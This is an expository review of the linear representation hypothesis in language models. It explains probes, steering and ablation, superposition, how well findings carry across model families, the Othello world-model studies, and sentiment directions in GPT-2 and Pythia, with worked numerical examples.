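# Linear Concept Representations Across Language Model Families and Generations

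## Directions, probes and the linear representation hypothesis

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. To do this, it computes long lists of numbers whose meanings no programmer chose. Each list can be treated as a point in a high-dimensional space. According to the linear representation hypothesis, concepts such as truth, sentiment and location correspond to directions in that space. If so, a concept can be read by taking a weighted sum of the numbers and changed by adding a fixed vector to them.

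The idea existed before the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" became common. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, searched Google Scholar for the phrase and counted two new papers in 2022, 11 in 2023, 149 in 2024 and 447 in 2025. These papers do not all use the phrase to mean the same thing. Four findings are easy to confuse: that a linear formula can read a concept from a model's internal representations, that the same formula works on new data, that the model relies on the corresponding direction when it produces text, and that other models have the same direction.

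### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a starting vector for each one. Most current language models are transformers, which pass these vectors through a stack of layers (12 in the smallest GPT-2 and 80 in the largest Llama 2). Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each token separately. Each part computes an update z and adds it to the vector x it receives, so the new vector is y = x + z. In a teaching example from Işık (2026), an MLP receives a vector that stands for the name Michael Jordan, checks it for "Michael", for "Jordan" and for the two together, and adds a component that stands for "plays basketball".

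This running vector is the residual stream, and its value at one layer for one token is an activation. An activation has 768 numbers in the smallest GPT-2 and 8,192 in the largest Llama 2. Because models have different numbers of layers, researchers often compare relative depth, which is a layer's position divided by the total number of layers. Layer 20 of 80 has a relative depth of 0.25. After the last layer, the model takes the dot product of the final activation λ(x) with an "unembedding" vector γ(y) for every token y in its vocabulary. The probability of y is proportional to exp(λ(x) · γ(y)).

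The individual coordinates of the residual stream have no special status. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains why with a thought experiment on word vectors. If we apply a random invertible matrix to the vectors and its inverse to the weights that come next, we get an identical model with completely different coordinates. Researchers therefore look for directions, which may involve all the coordinates.

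A model family is one developer's line of models, and a generation is one release in it. Many releases include a base model, which has learned only to predict text, and a post-trained version, which the developer has then tuned to follow instructions or preferences. The main families in this literature are:

- GPT-2 (OpenAI, 2019)
- Pythia (EleutherAI, 2023), a series from 70 million to 12 billion parameters that saw the same data in the same order
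- Llama (Meta): the first generation and Llama 2 in 2023, Llama 3 in 2024
- Mistral (Mistral AI, 2023), with Mixtral (2023), a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its parameters for each token
- Qwen (Alibaba): the first generation in 2023, Qwen2.5 in 2024, Qwen3 in 2025, Qwen3.5 in 2026
- Gemma (Google): the first two generations in 2024, Gemma 3 in 2025
- Mamba (2023), a state-space model, which has no attention and carries a fixed-size memory, the recurrent state, from token to token

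### How to make a probe

A linear probe is a linear classifier or regression that predicts a label from a model's activations while the model stays fixed. To make one for sentiment, a researcher collects reviews with known labels, runs each through the model, and records the activation at one chosen layer and token, often the last token of the text. The researcher sets aside some reviews for testing and uses the rest to fit a weight vector w and a constant b, so that each activation h gets the score w · h + b. The common methods differ in how they find w.

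Logistic regression turns the score s into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−s)), and searches for the w and b that make the known labels most probable. The result is a direction and a cut-off. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (Xiong, 2026) defines the attributes of a concept in this form, with one extra constant that sets how sharply the probability rises at the cut-off.

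The usual choice for a quantity such as latitude is ridge regression, which minimises the sum of squared errors plus a penalty, Σ(y − w · h − b)² + c‖w‖². The penalty matters because activations have thousands of coordinates, and an unpenalised regression with fewer examples than coordinates can usually fit its training data perfectly and still fail to predict new data.

Difference in means involves no search at all. It takes the average activation for one class and subtracts the average for the other.

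If a model had only two numbers per activation, three positive reviews might give (4, 1), (5, 3) and (6, 2), and three negative ones (1, 2), (2, 4) and (0, 3). The averages are (5, 2) and (1, 3), so the difference-in-means direction is v = (4, −1). Projecting an activation on v here means multiplying the matching coordinates and adding the products. Dividing by the length of v, √17, would turn the result into a distance along the direction but would not change the ranking. The cut-off is the score of the midpoint between the two averages, (3, 2.5), which is 4 × 3 − 2.5 = 9.5. A new review at (4, 4) scores 16 − 4 = 12, so the probe labels it positive.

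The same vector allows two interventions. Steering adds a direction to the activations. Adding v moves the negative review at (1, 2) to (5, 1) and raises its score from 2 to 19. Ablation removes a direction by subtracting each activation's component along v, after which every review scores zero. The review at (4, 4), for example, moves to about (1.18, 4.71). In a real model, the researcher then runs the remaining layers and checks whether the output has changed, which a probe alone cannot show.

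Unlike accuracy, the share of correct labels, AUROC does not depend on the cut-off. It is the chance that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose three positive test reviews score 17, 12 and 8, and three negative ones score 10, 4 and 2. The positive review scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.89 and a probe error, defined as 1 minus AUROC, of 0.11. Accuracy at the earlier cut-off of 9.5 is only four out of six. The gap can widen under transfer, when a researcher tests the probe on a dataset or task it was not fitted to, because a new kind of text may shift all the scores up or down without changing their order.

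When a probe predicts numbers, the standard measure is R-squared, the share of the variation that the probe predicts. It equals 1 minus the sum of squared errors divided by the sum of the true values' squared distances from their average. If three cities lie at latitudes 10, 30 and 50 and the probe predicts 14, 30 and 46, the squared errors add up to 32 and the squared distances to 800, so R-squared is 0.96.

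### King, queen and an early warning

The first well-known concept directions came from static word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector regardless of context. In *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013) took their word vectors from the input weights of a recurrent language model trained on 320 million words of broadcast news. They found that the step from "man" to "woman" is close to the step from "king" to "queen", so king − man + woman is very near queen. To answer "a is to b as c is to what?", they scaled the vectors to length one, computed b − a + c, and chose the word whose vector was at the smallest angle to the result.

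On 8,000 grammar questions, the largest vectors tested gave the right word 39.6% of the time, compared with a small fraction of a percent for guessing. Accuracy was 62.2% for verbs but 23.9% for adjectives.

Later embeddings did much better on the standard benchmark, the Google analogy test. Lee and colleagues cite 75% for GloVe, a set of vectors from 2014. Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka (2016), in *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings*, suspected that the mix of questions inflated the scores, since more than half of the semantic questions in the Google test are about countries and their capitals. They built a larger test, BATS, with 99,200 questions spread evenly over 40 relations. Their own GloVe model scored 80.4% on the Google test and 28.5% on BATS. It did comparatively well on inflections such as student/students. It reached 20% on only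 three of the ten relations that build one word from another, such as life/lifeless, and also did badly on synonyms and part-whole pairs.

The scoring was also lenient. The search skips the three words in the question, so an answer can count as correct even if king − man + woman lies closer to "king" than to "queen". However, a wrong answer does not prove that the information is missing. Methods that estimate a relation from a whole set of word pairs do considerably better on BATS than methods that use a single pair, according to *Bigger analogy test set (State of the art)*, a reference page of the Association for Computational Linguistics. The 2016 result does show that a success rate for "linear structure" means little without a list of the relations tested.

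### What "linear" can mean

Elhage and colleagues gave the hypothesis its current form. They describe an activation as a sum, x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …, where each W is the direction of one feature and each x is how strongly that feature is present. A feature may be a very complicated function of the text, because only the last step, from feature values to activation, has to be linear.

A network can represent more features than it has dimensions. An n-dimensional space can hold at most n mutually perpendicular directions, but exponentially many nearly perpendicular ones. Elhage and colleagues call the use of these extra directions superposition, and they produced it in tiny networks given five features to represent in two dimensions. When the features were often present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was absent 90% of the time, it represented all five, arranged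 as a pentagon. The drawback is interference: when one feature is present, its neighbours also appear weakly present.

The claim does not specify how many features it covers, a question that Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, took up in a 2024 essay, *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*. The weak form holds that some or many of the features a network uses are directions. The strong form holds that all of them are, "or the vast majority". Smith thought there was considerable evidence for the weak form but that the strong form was speculative, because finding many features that are directions does not show that the network uses nothing else. In a later review posted under the essay on the forum LessWrong, Smith wrote that "is wrong" would have made a better title than "could be wrong".

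Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, asked instead what it means for a single concept to be linear, and found three answers in use:

- Subspace: the differences between paired words, such as woman − man and queen − king, all point the same way.
- Measurement: a linear probe predicts the value of the concept.
- Intervention: adding a vector changes the concept in the output and leaves other concepts alone.

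The linear subspace hypothesis is older and stronger than any of these proposals. According to this hypothesis, *all* the information about a concept lies in one linear subspace. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023) credits the idea to Bolukbasi and colleagues (2016). A high probe score does not show that the hypothesis is true, because a probe can separate two classes very well along one direction while other directions carry the same information.

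Park and colleagues proved how their three answers connect in the final layer. If the differences between paired male and female words share a direction in the unembedding space, that direction can also be used to measure the concept. Given that the next word is either "king" or "queen", the log-odds between them are proportional to the dot product of the direction with the activation. An ordinary probe can also pick up correlated features. If French text were disproportionately about men, a probe for gender might learn to detect French as well. Steering needs a second vector, in the space of activations, that raises the odds of one concept without changing those of any concept that can vary independently of it.

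Comparing the two vectors, or measuring the angle between two concepts, requires an inner product, a rule that turns a pair of vectors into a number. Training does not determine one, because multiplying every unembedding vector by an invertible matrix A and every final activation by the inverse transpose of A leaves all the model's probabilities unchanged but can change the angles. For example, a shear can take the perpendicular vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) to (1, 0) and (1, 1), which are 45 degrees apart. Park and colleagues therefore chose a *causal inner product*, under which concepts that can vary independently are perpendicular. Gender and English/French can vary independently, as in king, queen, *roi* and *reine*, but English/French and English/Russian cannot. Under this inner product, the measuring vector and the steering vector for a concept coincide. Park and colleagues estimated it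 from the unembedding matrix of Llama 2 and found linear representations for a variety of concepts.

The unification applies more narrowly than its frequent citation suggests. Lee and colleagues point out that the proofs cover only the last layer, while most studies find that probing and steering work best in the middle layers. The orthogonality of concept directions is weak evidence for the theory, since random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly orthogonal anyway. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* reports the same orthogonality almost everywhere, including where the theory gives no reason to expect it.

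Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, divide the hypothesis differently, into two claims. Linear *representation* means that the activation is a weighted sum of feature directions. Linear *accessibility* means that a linear probe can recover each feature's value from that sum. They illustrate the difference with two features, "cat" and "happy". In invented numbers, suppose the cat direction is (1, 0) and the happy direction is (1, 1). A text with cat at 2 and happy at 3 then has the activation (5, 3). Projecting it on the cat direction gives 5 instead of 2, because the happy feature adds 3. The probe (1, −1) is perpendicular to the happy direction, so it removes that contribution and gives 2. The best vector for reading a concept may therefore differ from the vector the model adds to express it.

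The split also changes how many features fit into a layer. Suppose there are m possible features, of which at most k are present in any one text. If any decoding method is allowed, on the order of k log(m/k) dimensions are enough. Garg and colleagues proved that linear decoding is possible with about k² log m dimensions, but not with many fewer. Doubling the number of simultaneous features therefore requires about four times as many dimensions under linear decoding, rather than about twice as many. In both cases the number of possible features can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, which supports the idea of superposition. But a model could store a feature along a direction without any linear probe being able to recover it. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) makes a similar distinction, and calls superposition linear only where a linear decoder recovers the feature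 with an R-squared close to 1.

Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, conclude that the linear representation hypothesis is a family of related hypotheses. A difference-in-means vector is a displacement between points, whereas the weights of a logistic probe define a linear function that assigns each point a score. Researchers compare the two freely because both are lists of the same length, but they transform differently under a change of coordinates. The angle between them is therefore meaningful only once the researcher has specified an inner product.

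### What a counterexample refutes

Some concepts appear to need two or more dimensions together and do not split into independent single directions. The standard example of such a multidimensional feature is the days of the week, which lie on a circle in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. One such feature is enough to refute the strong form as Lee and colleagues word it, with "all". It does not refute the weak form or Smith's version of the strong form, which covers only a "vast majority". It also need not count against linearity in a broader sense, since Yao and colleagues count planes as well as lines as linear objects.

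Smith described another way the strong form of the hypothesis could fail. A chess program may reliably choose good moves without any internal variable that represents the rule it follows, because the skill is spread over many small computations. The program would then have no feature for that rule, linear or nonlinear.

The weak form is hard to refute because it says only that some linear features exist, and no number of failures contradicts that. Lee and colleagues imagine a defender responding to a counterexample with "well, that wasn't one of the *some* features!" Researchers can also redefine a feature after the fact, sometimes for good reason. Nanda and colleagues (2023) studied a model that had learned the board game Othello from records of moves. Linear probes for black versus white pieces reached only 62–75% accuracy, but probes for "mine" versus "yours" reached 99%. The apparent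 counterexample resulted from a poor choice of concept. New models pose a further difficulty because each has a new activation space on which nobody has yet tested the old claims.

Lee and colleagues propose replacing the general question with one about a specific model, layer, concept, dataset and tolerance ε. The concept is linearly represented in that setting if some linear map of the activations predicts it with an average loss of at most ε. Whether the model uses that representation is a separate claim, which requires an intervention that produces the matching change in the output. Under this definition, a claim about sentiment at layer 16 of Llama 2 can be false, and even if it is true, it does not by itself show anything about Llama 3.

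## What it takes for a finding to hold in another model

Suppose a researcher has found a sentiment direction in Llama 2 and wants to know whether Qwen3 has one too. Four different results could count as a yes:

- Refitting: a new probe, trained in the same way on Qwen3's activations, predicts sentiment.
- Transfer: a probe fitted to one dataset in Qwen3 also works on other data in Qwen3.
- Use: steering or ablation along the direction changes Qwen3's output as predicted.
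- Correspondence: some mapping between the two activation spaces takes Llama 2's direction to Qwen3's.

Refitting is the easiest to check, but it does not guarantee transfer. In *Beyond Fixed Directions*, Nabi (2026) looked for a direction in Qwen3-0.6B that separates reasoning problems from factual questions. At first, the reasoning problems were longer, and a classifier using only the token count was about 96.5% accurate. After Nabi matched the lengths, its accuracy fell to 65%. A probe that detected only length would have scored well on the original data in any model whose activations reflect length, but would have failed on the matched data. Truth probes can fail similarly when the kind of statement changes.

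A probe can also be accurate on new data even if the model does not use the information the probe recovers. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained small transformers on the board game Othello. In the last two layers of their eight-layer network, a linear probe recovered the state of each square with 99.5% accuracy in games it had not been trained on. But when they edited the activations in those layers to match a different board, the predicted moves did not fit the new board.

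Finally, steering can work in two models even when their directions for a concept do not fully correspond. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, steered Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B with difference-in-means directions. A direction transferred from another model by a linear map had 44–93% of the effect of the model's own direction, although some of the loss may come from the map.

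### Changing only the model

Lee and colleagues propose that a claim about linear representation concerns one model, layer, concept and dataset. If so, a replication should change the model and keep the other three fixed, which is hard to do.

The layer number has to change when the models differ in depth. Sadeghi and Becker used a relative depth of about 0.44, which is layer 14 of 32 in Llama and Qwen and layer 21 of 48 in Gemma. Layers at the same relative depth may not serve the same function in different models.

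Studies can use the same name for different concepts. Lee and colleagues give the example of gender, which one group of researchers studied through word pairs such as king and queen, and another through gender bias in sentences such as "I asked the nurse a question". Finding a direction for the first concept in a new model would not replicate a finding about the second. Some concepts depend on the model by definition. Sadeghi and Becker also looked for a direction for "unknown", and labelled a question as unknown if none of a model's six answers was correct. These labels agreed only moderately across the three models (Cohen's kappa of 0.56–0.65, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

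The dataset can change too, because each model family tokenizes text differently. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) had to add a fix for digits before the arithmetic questions would work in Mistral.

Each new model release raises the question of whether earlier findings still hold. Physicists do not face this problem, as Lee and colleagues point out, because the universe they study stays the same. Many papers nonetheless cite the linear representation hypothesis to justify using linear tools, sometimes based on results for other layers and unrelated concepts. If the hypothesis is false in the new setting, the measurements remain valid, but a nonlinear method might have found more.

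### When two sets of activations count as the same

Correspondence also depends on which mappings we allow. Yao and colleagues argue that every claim about a representation assumes some set of transformations that change only its description. In mathematical terms, this is a group acting on the activation space. They compare three groups, each contained in the one before:

- Affine maps apply any invertible matrix and then a shift. They preserve straight lines, the dimension of a subspace, and whether a flat boundary separates two classes.
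- Similarities allow only rotations, reflections, shifts and uniform rescaling. They also preserve angles.
- Isometries are similarities without the rescaling, so they preserve lengths and distances as well.

If two models' activations differ by an affine map, every linear probe in one has an equally accurate counterpart in the other, but the angles between concept directions can differ.

Steering vectors and probe weights also need different conversions. If an invertible matrix A maps the first model's activations to the second's, a steering vector v becomes Av, while probe weights w become the inverse transpose of A times w. For example, if A multiplies the second coordinate by ten, a steering vector (1, 1) becomes (1, 10), but probe weights (1, 1) become (1, 0.1). The converted probe preserves the original scores, so the point (3, 2), which scored 5, moves to (3, 20) and still scores 3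 + 2 = 5. The steering vector and probe weights, identical in the first model, are about 79 degrees apart in the second.

A mapping that is too flexible can make correspondence trivial. Given 1,000 texts and activations of 4,096 numbers, an invertible linear map can match any two models exactly, provided that neither model's activations are linearly dependent. A good fit is therefore evidence only on texts that weren't used to fit the map. Isometries, which preserve distances, are too strict, because models with different widths and training are unlikely to agree on absolute distances. In Sadeghi and Becker's experiment, the average variance within a class was about 0.01 per coordinate in Llama and 4,000–7,000 in Gemma, so a one-unit shift along a coordinate is about ten standard deviations in Llama and less than a sixtieth of one in Gemma.

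Yao and colleagues found that researchers often switch between these standards within a single analysis. Their main example is Arditi and colleagues' work on refusal, which used one difference-in-means vector in two ways. The vector's length mattered when they added it to activations, but only the line along which it pointed mattered when they removed its direction from activations. Both interventions worked, but they support different claims about "a single refusal direction", and replicating one would not automatically replicate the other.

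Any comparison between models has to allow for some transformations, because the architecture permits them without any change in the model's output. Inside an attention layer, each token has a "query" and a "key", and the model uses only the dot products between queries and keys. In the basic version of attention, we can multiply all the queries by an invertible matrix and all the keys by its inverse transpose without changing the output. The angle between two keys can therefore change while the model computes the same function. This transformation doesn't change the residual stream, so it does not rule out claims about angles there.

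Training produces one particular set of weights, and their geometry is a fact even if other weights might have computed the same function. Yao and colleagues accept this, but argue that the fact is only about those weights. To claim anything more general, a researcher has to show that the geometry is stable across training runs.

Nabi's main experiment shows how much the choice of standard matters. Nabi compared Qwen3-0.6B with a public version trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. A freshly fitted probe separated reasoning from factual questions perfectly in both models (an AUROC of 1.00), but the average cosine similarity between the two models' directions was only about 0.45. This is good evidence against reusing the original vector unchanged, but weaker evidence against correspondence, because the activations had moved as a whole. At the final layer, the average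 cosine similarity between the two models' activations for the same text was about 0.49, so some mapping might still take one direction to the other.

### Black and white, mine and yours

*Emergent World Representations* (2022) trained a network on sequences of legal Othello moves, with no information about the board or the rules. Nonlinear probes could recover the colour of the piece on each square, but linear probes did poorly. The network therefore looked like a counterexample to linear representation until researchers later relabelled the pieces.

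Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, studied the same network, which has eight layers and 512 numbers per activation. They changed the labels from black, white and empty to mine, yours and empty, where "mine" means the colour of the player about to move. Their accuracies on the test games were as follows:

| Method | Range across layers |
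|---|---|
| Linear probe on an untrained network | 34–37% |
| Guessing each square's most common state at that point in the game | 61.8% |
| Linear probe, black/white/empty | 62.2–75.0% |
| Nonlinear probe, black/white/empty | 63.4–98.7% |
| Linear probe, mine/yours/empty | 90.9–99.6% |

At its worst layer, the linear probe for colour was barely better than guessing.

The two sets of labels contain the same information once we know whose turn it is. We can code "mine" as +1 and "yours" as −1, and odd-numbered moves (when black plays) as +1 and even-numbered moves as −1. A piece is then black when the product of the two numbers is +1. No weighted sum of the two numbers equals their product, so a linear probe cannot compute the colour from them, but a nonlinear probe can. If the dataset contains only odd-numbered moves, black always means "mine", so a linear probe can read the colour too. Whether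 colour is "linear" in this network depends on which positions are in the dataset.

Nanda and colleagues warn against "projecting our preconceptions" onto a network. The opposite danger is that a researcher who tries enough definitions will eventually find one that a linear probe can read, so it matters that Nanda and colleagues also tested whether the network uses the directions their probe found. They added these directions to the residual stream to flip a piece from one player to the other, then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The average number of errors fell from 2.72 without the intervention to 0.10 with it, compared with 0.12 for a more complicated method based on the nonlinear probe.

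The mine/yours result held when Hazineh and colleagues trained their own networks. The board was linearly readable even in a one-layer network, but editing it did not change the network's moves as predicted. The same kind of edit worked in a four-layer network with one attention head per layer. The one-layer network may still use the board, because an edit made after its only layer has almost no computation left to influence. Edits to the last layers of the eight-layer network have the same limitation. Hazineh and colleagues suggest that this network has already used the board by then, since their edits worked best in the middle layers.

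### What a good score has to beat

A high probe score may reflect what the probe itself has learned, what is obvious from the text, or what any network with the same architecture would preserve, so each possibility needs its own control.

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) examined how much of a probe's accuracy could come from memorising words. They trained probes on ELMo, a recurrent language model from 2018, to identify parts of speech such as noun and verb. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, so that "cat" might always count as a verb. A probe can do well on this task only by memorising each word's label. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

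A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, so its selectivity, the difference between the two scores, was 26.0. A small neural network with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5. Its high control score shows that it could memorise almost any set of labels. Using a linear probe only partly guards against memorisation, since the linear probe still scored 71.2% on the control.

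The same experiments show why untrained networks are useful. A linear probe scored 96.3% on a version of ELMo whose context-processing layers had random weights, and 96.6% on the second layer of the trained model, so training barely improved accuracy. Selectivity was much higher in the trained layer, at 31.4 against 20.6, which suggests that its probe depended less on recognising individual words. A part-of-speech probe that reaches 96% in a new model may therefore show little more than that the model's activations identify the current word.

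Control tasks also have a weakness, because they assume that the activations contain nothing that helps with random labels. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probing method that scored 74.5% on a control task, which made it look like the least selective method tested, though other evidence in the paper suggested otherwise. When a model's activations identify each word clearly, a high control score can come from the activations as well as from the probe.

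The right control depends on the shortcut a probe might use. When the label is a number, researchers can shuffle the values between examples and check how much lower the error is with the real values, as in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021). The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether an activation from a model's step-by-step reasoning will lead to success when copied into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. The control therefore shuffles the labels only among activations at the same position. The real probes' AUROC was higher than the control's by an average of 0.28 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

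A control with random labels cannot show whether differences in wording give away the correct label. In Nabi's length-matched data, the real probe was 99.75% accurate and a probe with random labels was at chance, as it should be. But a classifier that used only word frequencies, without a language model, reached 96%, because mathematics problems and trivia questions use different words. The probe may still detect something more abstract, but vocabulary alone can explain all but at most four percentage points of its accuracy.

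A stricter test would hold out whole topics or sources. Nabi took reasoning problems from two datasets and factual questions from two others, so a probe could have been trained on one dataset of each kind and tested on the other two. Nabi instead mixed all four before splitting them into training and test sets, and did not claim that the direction carries over to other tasks.

### Readable directions that do not steer

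Even a probe that passes these controls may give a poor steering vector. Sadeghi and Becker studied why, using the family of directions (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ, where Δμ is the difference between the class averages, Σ describes how activations vary within each class, and I is the identity matrix. When λ is very large, the direction points along Δμ. As λ shrinks, coordinates on which each class varies little get more weight.

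Suppose the class means differ by (4, 1), and the variance within each class is 16 on the first coordinate and 0.25 on the second. With λ at zero, the formula gives a probe direction of (4/16, 1/0.25) = (0.25, 4). This probe relies almost entirely on the second coordinate, where the classes overlap less, even though most of the difference between the means is on the first. Its direction is about 72 degrees from the difference in means.

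To compare directions fairly, Sadeghi and Becker scaled each one until it disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated sentences by the same amount. For truthfulness, the best probe had 21–64% of the steering effect of the difference in means. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the difference in means, but a direction between the two steered 27–56% better. Much of that gain seems to come from a mismatch between the texts used for probing and for steering. When the texts matched, the gain disappeared in Llama and Gemma and shrank in Qwen. The more basic result, that the best steering direction is closer to the difference in means than the best probe is, held in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept.

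The difference in means is also unreliable. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) tested it in one model, Llama-2-7B-Chat, on 36 sets of questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. Steering worked well for some behaviours and hardly at all for others, and it moved some individual answers in the wrong direction. It worked better where the differences between paired examples pointed in similar directions and where the two classes overlapped little along the steering direction.

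This is consistent with the finding that good probes can steer badly, because the two studies measured separation along different directions. In Sadeghi and Becker's models, the best probes had an AUROC of 0.96–0.98, while the difference in means reached only 0.60–0.89. Even when a probe scores high, the classes can therefore overlap heavily along the direction a researcher would use for steering.

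Braun also derived steering vectors for the same behaviour from seven prompt formats. The vectors pointed in different directions but worked about equally well. Two steering vectors for the same behaviour can therefore have low cosine similarity even within one model, so low similarity between vectors from two models would not show that the models represent the behaviour differently.

Billa found that a trained probe was more than 93% accurate at every layer of Gemma-2-2B, but steering at the early layers had no effect. Billa's alternative measure, which requires no training, applies the model's own unembedding to an intermediate activation and checks whether the correct next token ranks first. Across 24 two-way concepts, such as which continent a place is in, a concept's best score at any layer had a rank correlation of 0.86–0.91 with its strongest steering effect in each of five models.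 This is probably because a steering vector raises a token's probability when it points towards that token's unembedding vector.

Part of this correlation comes from concepts that score near zero and hardly respond to steering. Without those concepts, the correlation falls to about 0.5 in Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-2-2B but stays above 0.8 in the larger models. The measure may also suit one-word facts better than broader attributes. Steering a factual answer at the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B did nothing, whereas Sadeghi and Becker steered truthfulness and sentiment from slightly before the middle of their models.

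Steering along a direction can also fail because the direction overlaps with computation the model needs. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) describes errors in medical question answering that a probe could detect but steering could not fix. The probe's confidence in a case was uncorrelated with the effect of steering on it (r = −0.002). About 88% of the direction's signal overlapped with task-relevant processing, and erasing the concept lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points.

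Billa did find one pattern that held across families. A concept's score in Gemma-2-2B predicted how strongly it would respond to steering in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, with rank correlations of 0.85 and 0.88. The models were similar in which concepts respond to steering, which doesn't require their directions to correspond.

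## Sentiment and emotion

Researchers were studying sentiment inside language models before today's large transformers existed. Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a recurrent network on 82 million Amazon product reviews. The network processed text one byte (roughly one character) at a time and kept a running memory of 4,096 numbers. It was trained only to predict the next byte, without any labels for positive or negative sentiment.

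Radford and colleagues then ran labelled reviews through the network and fitted a logistic regression to its final memory state, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. One of the 4,096 numbers in that state stood out. On IMDB film reviews, a cut-off on that number alone gave the right label 92.30% of the time, compared with 92.88% for a classifier that used all 4,096. Fixing the number at +1 made the network generate positive reviews, and fixing it at −1 made it generate negative ones, though some of the negative reviews still contained a positive sentence.

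This was evidence of both reading and use, but in one network trained only on product reviews, where sentiment is probably unusually helpful for predicting what comes next. On Yelp business reviews, the network's full memory state did slightly worse than a linear classifier based on short word sequences (95.22% against 95.64%). Radford and colleagues suggest that the network had learned little from product reviews about things like hospitality and atmosphere.

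### A direction in GPT-2 and Pythia

Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, looked for sentiment in general-purpose transformers, where a single coordinate of the residual stream has no special status. They used the smallest GPT-2 and Pythia models with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters. Their training texts came from a template, such as "I thought this movie was incredible, I enjoyed it", with either two positive or two negative words in the gaps. They recorded the activation at the adjective and found a direction in five ways:

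- Difference in means.
- Logistic regression.
- Principal component analysis (PCA), which ignores the labels and finds the direction along which the activations vary most.
- K-means, which also ignores the labels, splits the activations into two clusters and takes the step from one centre to the other.
- Distributed alignment search (DAS), which adjusts a direction until swapping activations along it changes the model's answer as much as possible.

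In the first layer of GPT-2, the cosine similarity between these directions ranged from 0.73 (DAS and k-means) to 0.99 (logistic regression and difference in means). None had a similarity above 0.03 with a random direction. On ordinary web text, GPT-4's positive or negative labels for the tokens with the most extreme scores matched the direction 78–89% of the time, depending on the method used to find it.

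A direction that represented only the sentiment of individual words would misclassify phrases like "don't doubt it". Tigges and colleagues collected 27 examples of negation and measured the negated word's score along the direction in GPT-2. Between the first and tenth layers, the score changed from positive to negative, or the reverse, in 78–100% of cases.

To test use, they took pairs of texts with opposite sentiment and replaced one text's value along the direction with the other's. They then checked whether the model's answer flipped. The second test set was the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of sentences from film reviews that people have labelled. These are the best results at any layer of Pythia-1.4B:

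| Direction | Answers flipped, template reviews | Answers flipped, Treebank |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | 100.0% | 53.5% |
| Logistic regression | 86.4% | 16.8% |
| Difference in means | 81.8% | 17.4% |
| K-means | 72.7% | 14.8% |
| PCA | 72.7% | 12.3% |
| Random | 0.0% | 0.6% |

Every method beat the random direction on the Treebank, so the directions transfer from the template to real reviews, though most transfer only weakly. The methods are also less interchangeable than the cosine similarities suggest, although those similarities come from a different model. DAS has an advantage because it is trained to change the model's answer. Tigges and colleagues warn that it can overfit and push activations outside the range the model normally produces.

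The ablation experiment used Pythia-2.8B and only Treebank sentences that contained a comma and that the model had classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. Removing the DAS direction from every token at every layer lowered it to 62%. Since guessing would give 50%, the model lost 76% of its accuracy above chance. Removing random directions changed accuracy by less than one point. The model therefore depends heavily on one direction to classify sentiment, but the remaining 24% of its above-chance accuracy must come from something else.

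### Sentiment stored at commas

When Tigges and colleagues removed the sentiment direction only at commas, which are neither positive nor negative, accuracy still fell by 18 points, or 36% of the above-chance accuracy. Their explanation is that attention heads copy sentiment from the emotional words to a nearby neutral token, where later layers read it. They call this summarization, and also found it at full stops and nouns such as "movie".

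Tigges and colleagues tested the idea more directly with short stories about two people, one who loves parties and one who hates them. Both receive an invitation to a gala, and Pythia-2.8B has to predict whether one of them feels "excited" or "nervous". The researchers swapped in activations from a story with the opposite preferences, while holding the model's attention pattern fixed. Swapping the activations for the whole phrases about parties, including their commas, reduced the gap between the two answers by 75%. Swapping those for the words alone reduced it by 38%, and swapping those for the commas alone reduced it by 37%.

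The summary at the full stops became more important as the story got longer. The full stop after each phrase had 0.29 times the effect of the phrase itself when nothing separated the preferences from the question, and 1.15 times the effect when 22 irrelevant tokens followed each phrase. A researcher who probes only the emotional words, or only the last token, could miss much of the information the model uses.

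### What one direction leaves out

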